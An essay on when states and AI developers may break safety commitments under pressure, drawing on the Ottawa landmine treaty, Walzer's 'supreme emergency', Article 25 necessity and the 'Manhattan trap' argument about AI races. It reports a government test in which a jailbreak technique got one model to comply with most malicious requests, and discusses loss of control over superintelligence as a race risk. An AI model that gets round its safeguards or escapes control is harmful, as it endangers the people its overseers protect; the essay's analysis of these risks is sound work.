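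Ukraine was in that position. It had ratified the convention in 2005 and was already at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it had decided instead to "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Its notice, the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and cites only the Vienna Convention of 1969, which governs treaties. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine's own legislation relied on Article 62 of that convention, which allows a state to stop applying a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee.

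It is hard to argue that the negotiators of a treaty on weapons of war did not foresee war. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) adds that the negotiators explicitly rejected a temporary exception, proposed in 1997, for conflicts with a state outside the treaty, which is almost exactly Ukraine's situation. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* points out that Ukraine also cannot cite Russia's use of mines as a reason to suspend the treaty, because Russia never joined it.

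Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members adopted a report, quoted by Norwegian People's Aid, affirming that "the Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". Many members also called on the five departing states to reverse their decisions.

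The members gave Ukraine much the same answer that the Nuremberg judges had given the generals, although Ukraine had been invaded and its claim deserved far more sympathy. The result is awkward, because the country with the most urgent military need had to keep the ban while five neighbours at peace were free to drop it. Someone who thinks need should decide which countries may drop the ban would want the opposite. But armies at war nearly always claim urgent need, so a ban that made an exception for it would rarely survive the start of a war.

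### What the mines would add

The five governments assert in their notices that mines would help them, but they offer no evidence. Estonia openly said it based its decision on "the assumption that anti-personnel mines could have a considerable role" in restricting an invasion.

The Red Cross disputes the assumption. Its vice-president told a meeting of the treaty's members that people had seriously questioned the value of these mines for defence or deterrence even before 1997, according to the ICRC. Two of its specialists, Tollefsen and Evans, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology has since made them less relevant. The organisation wants the ban to survive, so it is not a disinterested judge of the weapon. It also holds that some weapons are unacceptable however useful they are militarily, so it would still support the ban even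 if the governments were right about the tactics.

Mines have plainly mattered in Ukraine, but Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality*, a brief from an Estonian think tank, that the Ottawa ban covers anti-personnel mines and not anti-vehicle mines. When a minefield stops a column of tanks, much of the effect may come from anti-vehicle mines, which the five states could have used anyway. Armies traditionally mix the two kinds so that enemy soldiers cannot easily lift the anti-vehicle mines by hand. That is a good reason to expect some extra benefit from anti-personnel mines, but the notices do not show how large it is.

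A defence ministry could answer that it would rather have a weapon it doesn't need than need one it doesn't have. Poland's exit gave it such an option. Mail.ru's *СМИ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland could now mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose. A deputy minister said the country would make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War and might export some to Ukraine.

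Keeping an option open is sensible when it costs only money, but keeping this one open also meant that five states left the treaty at a bad time. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot have caused that increase, since the earliest took effect four days before the end of the year, but they probably make it harder to shame governments that lay mines elsewhere.

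The case for the mines is stronger when we consider how they look to the state across the border. Jervis's security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that the other arms in response and both may end up worse off. He argued that the dilemma is mildest when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A minefield inside Poland cannot be used to invade Russia, so Moscow may dislike it but has little reason to fear it.

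### Getting ahead in military AI

Military AI does much worse on that test. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and create an "AI-first" fighting force, as Peter Quaranto writes for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. Dominance goes beyond matching a rival, because two countries cannot both dominate. A rival that reasons the same way will therefore treat American success as a cause for alarm.

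Competitive pressure may already be discouraging restraint in AI. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) describes Washington and Beijing as aware of the dangers of advanced AI but unwilling to slow down, because each worries that restraint would give the other a strategic advantage. Quaranto writes that the United States is among the powerful countries that oppose talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention.

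Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the most developed argument for a lead. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. Militaries could field new capabilities within weeks. The countries that build the best systems will also shape the rules for using them. Anthropic concludes that democracies must lead, and believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028.

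Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race between the United States and China would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It does not conclude that American companies should drop their safeguards. A comfortable American lead would relieve the pressure, so Anthropic wants to hold China back by closing loopholes in American export controls on advanced chips and stopping Chinese labs from harvesting the outputs of American models on a large scale to copy them. These measures would also hurt Anthropic's competitors.

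Anthropic cites fairly specific evidence that Chinese labs are short of computing power. In one analysis, China's Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also cites a US government test of a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This result supports the worry about careless rivals, though it covers only one Chinese model and one technique.

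Anthropic has less evidence about what a lead would be worth. It estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead, but it rejects the idea that one side can win the race for good, so a lead would have to be renewed continually. Anthropic argues that a lead would compound because better models help build their successors, but its picture of 2028 is a hypothetical scenario. Sources also disagree about how military the Chinese effort is. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an earlier essay critical of American policy, contends that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. Anthropic says that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

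Even with a secure lead over China and only American labs at the frontier, as in Anthropic's favourable scenario, each lab would still have domestic rivals ready to exploit a pause. The lead would make it safer for Congress to restrain them all, but the paper's three recommendations, on export controls, the copying of models and the promotion of American AI abroad, would not require any American lab to use the extra time for safety. Amodei later called for a law covering the whole industry, which would address that gap.

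A step that one state considers defensive can look like a threat to its rival. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. From an American point of view this was a defensive step, but a Chinese analyst whom Anthropic quotes said China was "still sharpening our swords" when the other side produced "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Both descriptions are fair, because a model that finds flaws for the people repairing them can find the same flaws for attackers. Anthropic warns that China could have used such a model to break into American infrastructure if a Chinese lab had built it first.

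Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety, because it would give the United States more leverage. The Cairo Review warns instead that if either government believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may consider cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centres that train the most advanced models, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes the chips. The essay also recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Neither prediction has been tested, because no country has held a lead as large as the one Anthropic proposes. But Anthropic's case for breathing space assumes that China would spend those 12 to 24 months trying to catch up or negotiate, even though it would also have the most reason to use force during that period.

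## The case for a narrow emergency exception

A government that matches its rivals drops a rule for as long as they ignore it, possibly permanently. Many people find that too permissive, but they also can't accept that a government should keep every rule while an enemy massacres its citizens. Walzer (1977) takes a middle position in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He argues that a country must obey the ban on attacking civilians even when it will lose a war by doing so, and may break it only in what he calls a supreme emergency.

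Walzer borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who had used it too early. In the winter of 1939–40 Churchill was the minister in charge of the navy, and he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop shipments of Swedish iron ore to Germany. He told the cabinet that this was a supreme emergency, although the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and the real danger came a few months later, when France fell. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and secured its ore supply for the rest of the war. Walzer concludes that the British were hoping for a quick victory at the Norwegians' expense.

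### Close and horrifying

Walzer holds that the danger in a supreme emergency must be imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind". People at war rarely agree on how serious a danger is, so they tend to argue only that it is close. For example, the British politician Stanley Baldwin wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that a losing country always has its back to the wall, but that defeat may mean losing anything from a strip of territory to millions of lives. He also rejects the claim that people in danger inevitably attack the innocent. Individuals often have a duty to accept risks, and even to die, rather than kill a bystander.

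Nazism was horrifying enough to meet the second condition. Walzer thinks, with some hesitation, that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would meet it too. He argues that leaders may not sacrifice their fellow citizens for a moral rule, although they may sacrifice themselves.

He believes that both conditions held from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Germany was winning everywhere and Britain could attack it only with bombers. The bombers were very inaccurate. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of them attacked their targets, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles, which is roughly one bomber in five overall. The smallest target they could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city, and from November 1940 their orders were to aim at city centres.

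Walzer describes this decision as a wager. Churchill's government knew that it would kill innocent people and could only guess whether their deaths would help to prevent a Nazi victory. He argues that it had to take the bet if it had looked hard for other ways to avoid defeat and found none. But by July 1942, Churchill was saying that Russian resistance and American help had opened other possibilities. The emergency had therefore passed, but the raids continued until the spring of 1945, and most of their victims died in this later period.

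A government also can't use a danger it created as an excuse. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima by citing the huge number of people who would have died in an invasion of Japan. Walzer answers that the United States was itself threatening to invade, because it insisted on unconditional surrender. Unlike the British in 1940, who feared what Germany would do to them, the Americans in 1945 were comparing two things they might do themselves, and they had not tried negotiating.

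### Wrong even when necessary

Walzer argues that a leader who bombs a city in a real supreme emergency does what the office requires and still commits murder. Its residents have done nothing to lose their right to life, and the emergency overrides that right without cancelling it. Sometimes a politician can prevent something terrible only by doing something that remains wrong, which philosophers call the problem of dirty hands.

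Walzer thinks Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers from February 1942, was an awkward attempt to deal with such guilt. Unlike other well-known commanders, Harris did not receive a peerage after the war. A plaque in Westminster Abbey names the dead pilots of Fighter Command, but Bomber Command, which lost far more, had no plaque when Walzer was writing. Since the emergency ended a few months after Harris took over, most of what he did was indefensible on this view, though his government believed it was necessary. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to praise the crews' courage and admit openly that the bombing was wrong. Without that admission, he thinks the snub at least helped reaffirm the rule.

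It sounds contradictory to tell a leader that she must do something and that doing it is wrong. Brian Orend tries to avoid the contradiction by treating a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every option is wrong. He argues that a nation in mortal terror will do whatever it takes to survive, and that others may excuse its actions without calling them right. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds this unconvincing as an account of how governments behave. A soldier may panic on the battlefield, but ministers and generals discuss the bombing of cities in committees, where they have time to weigh the alternatives. Primoratz thinks there is no contradiction, because one duty can outweigh another. In his view, a leader who breaks the outweighed duty does the right thing overall but still has reason to regret breaking it.

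Walzer reserves the idea of dirty hands in war for cases where a leader intends to kill innocent people. Neu objects in *The supreme emergency of war* that a leader who foresees such deaths without intending them faces the same predicament. The objection matters for AI companies because a developer that weakens a safeguard doesn't intend harm but may know that it is making harm more likely.

### Rawls and the threshold

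The American political philosopher John Rawls accepted a similar exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought Britain might justifiably have bombed German cities while it stood alone and had no other means of breaking Germany's superior power. In his view, that period lasted at least until the Soviet Union repelled the first German assault in late 1941, and possibly until the end of the battle of Stalingrad in February 1943. Even in hindsight, then, two philosophers could date the end of the same emergency months apart.

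Rawls's exemption also differs slightly from Walzer's in what it protects. Rawls stressed the threat that Nazism posed to civilised life everywhere and to constitutional democracy, while Walzer would extend the exception to any political community in danger of massacre or enslavement.

Both views are forms of threshold deontology. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Threshold deontologists believe this holds only until the harm of keeping a duty passes some level, after which the right act depends on the results. On this view, a leader may not kill one innocent person to save two, or twenty, but she may if the number who would otherwise die is above the threshold.

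It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. If it is 1,000 lives, a leader may not kill one person to save 999 but may kill one to save 1,000, and it is hard to see why one more life should change so much. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions have blurred edges. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. That is a decent reply to the charge that thresholds make no sense, but it is less helpful to a leader who has to decide a case near the threshold, which is the kind of case people argue about.

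The threshold must also rise with the harm the leader would do, since a danger that justifies killing one person doesn't automatically justify killing 900. Walzer says the whole bombing campaign killed some 300,000 Germans. At a ratio of 1,000 lives saved for each life taken, it would have had to save 300 million people. Walzer would reject this calculation. If only the number of lives mattered, large nations would have wider rights than small ones, and he doubts that they do. He thinks the destruction of a people is a different kind of loss from a large number of separate deaths.

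### What the law allows

International law has a comparable exception. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which the UN body completed in 2001, lets a state plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if:

- breaking it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
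- the obligation does not itself rule out the plea;
- the state has not contributed to the situation.

Under the articles that follow, the plea cannot excuse a breach of the most basic norms, such as the bans on genocide and aggression. The state must comply again once the necessity has passed, and it may still owe compensation. This is close to a legal version of dirty hands, because a state with a good excuse can still owe something to those it has harmed.

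The plea is of little help to generals. The commission's commentary explains that the law of war already allows for military necessity where its drafters intended, which is essentially what the Krupp judges had said. Human rights treaties also have their own emergency clauses.

The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared damage to the environment and its water supply. The judges accepted that these were essential interests but found the dangers too uncertain, and thought Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. Hungary had also helped bring the situation about. The judges added that a state cannot decide alone whether the conditions are met, and that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to happen.

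A year earlier, in its July 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the same court found that using or threatening to use them would generally be contrary to the law of war. It could not decide whether this was also true in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

In the passage, the judges said only that they could not reach a conclusion, though governments sometimes treat it as permission. In the same opinion, they wrote that states must never make civilians the object of attack. A state that relied on the lack of a conclusion would therefore have a better case for using a small weapon against a fleet at sea than for destroying a city, which Walzer's exception would sometimes allow. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, reads Walzer as thinking aloud about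 situations in which the ordinary restraints on war are no longer viable, rather than proposing to change the law. On that reading, the legal ban stays absolute, and a leader who breaks it has to answer for it afterwards.

### Who may claim the exception

If Britain may bomb cities when it fears destruction, its enemies might claim the same right. One reply is that only the side with a just cause qualifies for the exemption. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, counts being the victim of aggression among Walzer's conditions, and *How Just War Theory May Survive* likewise reserves the exemption for states that were right to go to war. Germany therefore could not have claimed the exemption in 1945, even though its own cities were falling.

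This works in principle, but most governments believe that they are the victims. Primoratz cites Stephen Nathanson, another critic of Walzer, who pointed out that many Americans would have called the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, while Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw American power in the same way. Primoratz answers that people can misapply any moral rule, but this does not address a contest in which nobody has attacked yet. Two countries racing to build powerful AI can each claim the exception against the other, and the test of aggression rules out neither claim.

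The philosopher C.A.J. Coady asks why states should be allowed to break the rule to survive. If they may, he argues, then perhaps so may a rebel movement, a huge corporation on which many people depend, or an individual. He intends this as a warning. The exception is persuasive because it is rare, and each new claimant makes it more common, so he would rather have no exception.

Walzer admits that an individual may not kill a bystander to save himself, and that he can't fully explain why a community may do so to save itself. He developed an answer in *Emergency ethics* (1988), arguing that a political community connects people with their ancestors and descendants, and that its destruction ends a way of life as well as many lives. Critics thought that this put communities above persons. *'Supreme Emergencies', ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* defends him by arguing that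 a community matters because of what it gives its members, whose identities it has shaped. Primoratz accepts much of this but applies it to peoples, including those without a state, and thinks that corporations and individuals are in a different position. This distinction seems right, because a company's closure can ruin a town but rarely ends a language, a religion or a nation's collective memory.

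An emergency may not involve an enemy. A deadly flu virus might emerge among farmers who know nothing about it, and the only way to save a neighbouring country might be to force drugs on them that will kill some of them. The danger would be imminent and horrifying, so a version of Walzer's argument could apply even though the farmers belong to no hostile power. His emphasis on communities also produces a strange result. If the drugs killed many people scattered across several countries, no community would disappear, while doing nothing might wipe out one very small one. A government that considered only the survival of communities could then choose to use the drugs, even if they killed far more people.

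It would be odd to care about extinction only when somebody intends it, so the exception should also cover threats without an aggressor, which might include a loss of control over advanced AI. A better way to keep the exception narrow than excluding such threats is to count the harm to everyone, including people outside the community that wants to break the rule.

### Raising the bar

Primoratz thinks that Walzer's exception is too loose. Walzer variously describes the danger that would justify killing civilians as a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism across a continent, the enslavement or extermination of one nation, and a threat to a community's "survival and freedom". Primoratz can't make sense of a threat to morality itself, since even prisoners and guards in Nazi and Soviet camps went on reasoning about right and wrong. He rejects the last description because it could cover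 a mere loss of independence. He also excludes enslavement because people can hope to escape from it, terrible as it is. He would allow the killing of civilians only to prevent a "moral disaster", by which he means the extermination of a people or its violent removal from its land.

Primoratz also objects to Walzer's account of the wager. Walzer says that nobody in a supreme emergency can be sure what will work, so the leader must take the best advice and act. Primoratz replies that this gives too little weight to the gravity of killing innocent people. He argues that the leader must not do it, however desperate her position, unless she has very strong reasons to believe that it will work and that nothing else will.

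By this standard Britain probably had no right to bomb German cities even in 1940. Its bombers seldom came within five miles of their targets, so it had little reason to expect that bombing would stop Hitler, and Primoratz elsewhere calls the campaign an indefensible atrocity. The doctrine's most famous example may therefore not satisfy it. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's version as already "tightly cabined", and its conditions are strict as written. But Churchill's use of "supreme emergency" over Norway suggests that a leader can sincerely believe the conditions are met long before they are.

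Primoratz still refuses to make the ban absolute. Critics warn that any exception will invite others, and he agrees that it may. But he asks us to imagine telling a people facing extermination that they must accept it because an exception for them would set a bad example.

### Six conditions

Walzer, Primoratz and the international lawyers disagree about a good deal, but their conditions fit together into a usable checklist. A party that wants to suspend a commitment should be able to show that:

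1. the danger is grave, and worse than the harm that breaking the commitment may do to anyone;
2. it is imminent, so that waiting would remove the chance to prevent it;
3. nothing less harmful would work;
4. there is strong evidence that breaking the commitment would work;
5. the party did not substantially contribute to the danger;
6. the exception will end at a point that others can recognise.

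The first three conditions appear in both *Just and Unjust Wars* and Article 25. The fourth comes from Primoratz. The fifth appears in Article 25 and in the argument about Hiroshima, and the sixth reflects the point that Britain's emergency ended in 1942.

All six conditions have to hold, which makes the test harder to meet than it looks. If a leader is 80 per cent confident of each condition and her judgments are independent, she should be only about 26 per cent confident (0.8⁶) that all six hold. Real judgments overlap, so the figure might be higher, but the case for an exception can still be poor even when the evidence for each condition is fairly persuasive.

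These conditions come from arguments about killing civilians, and breaking most promises does less harm than that. Under the first condition, the danger is judged against the harm of the breach, so a company that publishes a safety report three weeks late because of a cyberattack doesn't have to prove that a nation is in danger. Dropping a safeguard that prevents a model from helping someone make a biological weapon is closer to the original case, because it could kill civilians who haven't agreed to the risk.

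### A firm losing its market

Suppose a frontier developer has a new model that needs four more months of safety testing, and a rival will release an equally good one in two. The developer expects to lose many customers and proposes to skip half the tests.

The danger is close enough, but neither losing customers nor going bankrupt is grave in the relevant sense. Skipping the tests isn't a last resort either, since the company could cut its prices, release a weaker model that it has already tested, or raise money to get through a bad year. The exception would also never end, because a company in a competitive market always has a rival about to release something. So three of the six conditions fail, and showing this doesn't require a forecast about AI.

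The company could instead describe the danger as Anthropic's policy does: if it falls behind, careless developers will lead the field and may cause a catastrophe. That would be grave enough, but whether it is imminent depends on disputed forecasts about what the next models can do. The fourth condition also becomes a serious obstacle, because skipping the company's own tests does not make the rival's model safer. It only keeps the company in business, in the hope that it will later use its influence to reduce the risk. That benefit depends on several uncertain steps, while the untested model poses a risk from the day it is released.

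The company has also helped create the pressure it wants to cite as a justification, because each strong model it releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Any frontier developer would find this hard to deny, though a small company new to the market might have a better answer. Anthropic's original footnote about an "extreme emergency" came much closer to meeting these conditions, because it required an imminent global catastrophe and a role for AI in stopping it.

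### A state that fears falling behind

Suppose intelligence officials tell a president that a hostile power is six months away from AI that could disable her country's armed forces. They advise her to suspend the rules that require thorough testing of military AI before use. This case is much harder than the company's and depends more on forecasts.

Whether the danger is grave depends on what the rival would do with its superiority. The term "decisive superiority" describes what a rival could do and gives little indication of what it wants. If the rival would exterminate or expel her people, even Primoratz would accept that the first part of the test holds. If it would force her to give up some territory or follow its foreign policy, he would not, and Walzer probably wouldn't either.

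Imminence is even harder to judge, because the rival's superiority could arrive in six months and an attack might never come. Elsewhere in his book, Walzer sets three conditions for a threat serious enough to justify striking first: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a great increase in risk from waiting. He doesn't count the ordinary preparations of an arms race as a threat unless they break an agreed limit. Suspending a testing rule is less drastic than striking first, so the president might reasonably accept somewhat weaker evidence for it. But a rival that is merely training a better model would meet only the condition about waiting, and only if its lead would be permanent.

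Her advisers can say that by the time the hostile intent is manifest, it will be too late to respond. This is their best point, and it is right if a lead in AI is decisive and irreversible. But it is a forecast that nobody has been able to test. The judges in the Danube case would have counted a distant danger if it was certain to arrive, and predictions about AI are far from certain.

She would also need evidence that suspending the rules would close the gap. If testing takes up 10 per cent of development time, dropping it for six months saves about 18 days. That could matter in a close race, but it won't be enough for a country that is half a year behind. If testing takes up half of development time, dropping it saves much more time but also makes it much more likely that the army will rely on a system that fails in its first battle. In the meantime, she could protect military networks,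 keep older weapons that work without them, restrict the rival's supply of chips or propose talks. The last resort condition is therefore not met unless her advisers can explain why none of these would be enough.

People will probably dispute whether her country contributed to the danger. If it announced that it would dominate military AI, as the United States did in January 2026, the rival may be hurrying for the same reason she wants to. A country that had kept to moderate limits and offered to negotiate would have a stronger claim.

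The history of the atomic bomb shows how such exceptions can outlast the emergency that justified them. Scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, urged President Roosevelt to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would do so first. In November 1944 they learned that the German project had made little progress. Walzer writes that this ended their supreme emergency but not the programme, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never posed the same threat. Albert Einstein said he would never have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail. Walzer adds that supreme emergency became "a permanent condition" once both superpowers had nuclear weapons. A race for superiority in AI could also make the suspension permanent, because each new generation of models would give the president another reason to renew it.

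If she acts at all, the six conditions support a much smaller step than her advisers want. She could suspend one testing rule for one defensive system, for a fixed period, after people outside the programme had checked the intelligence about the rival. If the rival's project turned out to have stalled, the rule would automatically come back into force.

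## The case for keeping commitments at a cost

A company or state that refuses even a narrow exception will sometimes keep a promise when breaking it looks likely to do more good. Defenders of this policy have appealed to integrity, the usefulness of binding oneself, the danger that racing creates, and the poor judgement of those who declare emergencies. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the others.

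### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a fictional chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research harder.

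A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, will normally tell George to take the job, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams complains in *Against Utilitarianism* that utilitarians find this answer obvious. He thinks they have left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the other man develops a terrible weapon, a utilitarian will hold George's failure to prevent it against him in much the same way as if he had made it himself.

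For Williams, the missing element is integrity, by which he means wholeness rather than honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought that people's actions should flow from the commitments around which they have built their lives. If George has to drop his opposition to these weapons whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation, his actions are no longer really his own. Some utilitarians have proposed counting integrity as one more good in the calculation. Williams rejected this because a person who weighs his deepest convictions against other goods in this way has already stopped holding them in the way that mattered.

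Williams was not defending an absolute ban. In his other famous example, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can object that George's integrity does not protect the people whom the more zealous chemist's weapons would kill. On most moral views, people should set aside even a deep commitment when enough lives are at stake. Valuing integrity also does not settle which commitments a person should have. An executive who has spent her life trying to prevent an AI catastrophe could say, as sincerely as George, that her convictions require her to keep competing.

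Consequentialists can sometimes support a refusal because it may influence others. Williams thought this would make no difference in George's case, because George is too obscure to set a precedent. But rivals watch frontier developers and governments, so a consequentialist has to count the influence of their example. Williams's own argument fits companies less well, because a company's staff and directors come and go, and it has no life to build around a conviction. The argument applies more directly to the employees who would do the work, such as the former researcher who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind* after trying to hold the company to its commitment against supporting killer robots.

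In *Great Power, Responsibility, and Killing in War*, Underwood (2025) makes a similar argument for armies. Underwood, a philosopher and retired US Army colonel, defends a strict ethics of killing, under which soldiers must ask what each person has done before they may kill him. He thinks it would be a mistake to abandon this ethics just because great powers are competing again. A powerful army may be able to do wrong and go unpunished, like the man in Plato's story of the ring of Gyges who can make himself invisible and gets away with killing a king. Underwood argues that such an army should behave well even against enemies who don't, because otherwise it is lying to itself about its values.

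Underwood adds that greater power brings greater obligations. If precise weapons make it easier to protect civilians, an army has less excuse for failing to protect them, and it might give up a little effectiveness to offer its enemies a choice before it strikes. This argument depends on the weapons being as precise as their makers promise, and it hardly applies to restraint that might lose a war. But he is right that competition alone does not change whom soldiers may kill, so civilians do not become legitimate targets when their government buys better missiles.

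### Tied to the mast

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He knew the song would make him want to go to them, so beforehand he plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release.

A safety promise can work the same way. A company makes it while little is at stake, so that it will hold when a rival's launch tempts the company to cut corners. If the company may drop the promise as soon as keeping it puts it at a disadvantage, the promise will bind it only when it had little reason to cut corners anyway.

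Schelling, the economist who wrote about the hockey helmets, was interested in how binding yourself changes what other people do. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. A company's promise of restraint can instead encourage rivals to press ahead, because they learn from it when the company will hold back. This is the danger in a prisoner's dilemma, where rivals can use that knowledge to overtake the company. In an assurance game, the same knowledge reassures rivals, who would also rather hold back.

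In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment device could bind a state that thinks its survival is at stake. A commitment device is anything that penalizes breaking a promise, and it works fully only if keeping the promise becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. A public statement is a weak device because the main penalty for breaking it is lost credibility.

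Companies have less to lose than states, so they can bind themselves more strongly. For example, a company could deposit $1 billion with a trustee, who would give the money away if the company released a model without the promised tests. The company would then do better to wait if early release were worth $600 million, but not if it were worth $3 billion.

The best reply to these arguments is that a badly drafted promise should be revised. People who write rules for technology that does not exist yet will get some of them wrong, and a company gains nothing by running a test that turns out not to measure anything. Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, but they should have untied him if the ship had started to sink. Karnofsky's complaint that some of Anthropic's old security standards were impossible to meet was partly about how they were drafted.

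Anyone who wants to escape a promise will start to notice mistakes in it. One way to tell a real mistake from an excuse is to ask whether the objection would still apply if there were no competitors. For example, if a firm promised to run a test that turns out to be useless, that objection applies whether or not a rival is about to launch. But if the only objection is that running the test will let the rival get ahead, the promise isn't mistaken, because it was made for that situation.

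A company could also apply each revision of its commitments only from its next generation of models onward. It could still correct real mistakes, but it would gain much less by claiming under pressure that a commitment was mistaken. Delay might occasionally be dangerous, which is a reason to include a narrow emergency exception.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win a race to artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence from two assumptions that supporters of the race hold: the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and put their own survival first. They conclude that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid to race, for three reasons.

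One danger is war, for much the reason the Cairo Review gave. A decisive system would have to overcome a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, so China or Russia would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't realise what was coming, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but it would need enormous data centres, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

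Another risk of racing is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if they couldn't control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that building one before rivals could catch up or intervene would probably require a very sudden leap in capability. Such a leap would leave little time to develop controls, and a race would draw money and staff away from that work.

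Power would also become concentrated at home, so the United States could lose its own democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. The government would have built the system quickly and secretly, without consulting the public.

Katzke and Futerman argue from these three dangers that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. The danger of concentrated power cannot establish this by itself. It gives American voters an excellent reason to oppose a race, but the people who would hold that power might welcome it, and Beijing has no obvious reason to hold back for the sake of American democracy.

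The danger of war is a stronger reason for restraint, because a state that raced alone would give its rival a strong motive to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. But players in a war game risk nothing, and a real government might believe that it could deter an attack or hide its project.

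The conclusion depends mostly on the risk of losing control, which would harm even a winner that had kept its secret, deterred its enemies and cared nothing for democracy. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. Their own example shows that a moderate risk may not be enough to deter a state. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the US government thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, because building carries the lower chance of disaster.

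An agreement with good inspections could reverse this by cutting the chance of a Chinese project to, say, 5 per cent. A different view of which outcome is worst could also reverse it. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the chance of a loss of control would be 2 per cent and the chance of Chinese dominance 18 per cent. Holding back would then be the better choice if losing control were more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton thought the difference was enormous. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere.

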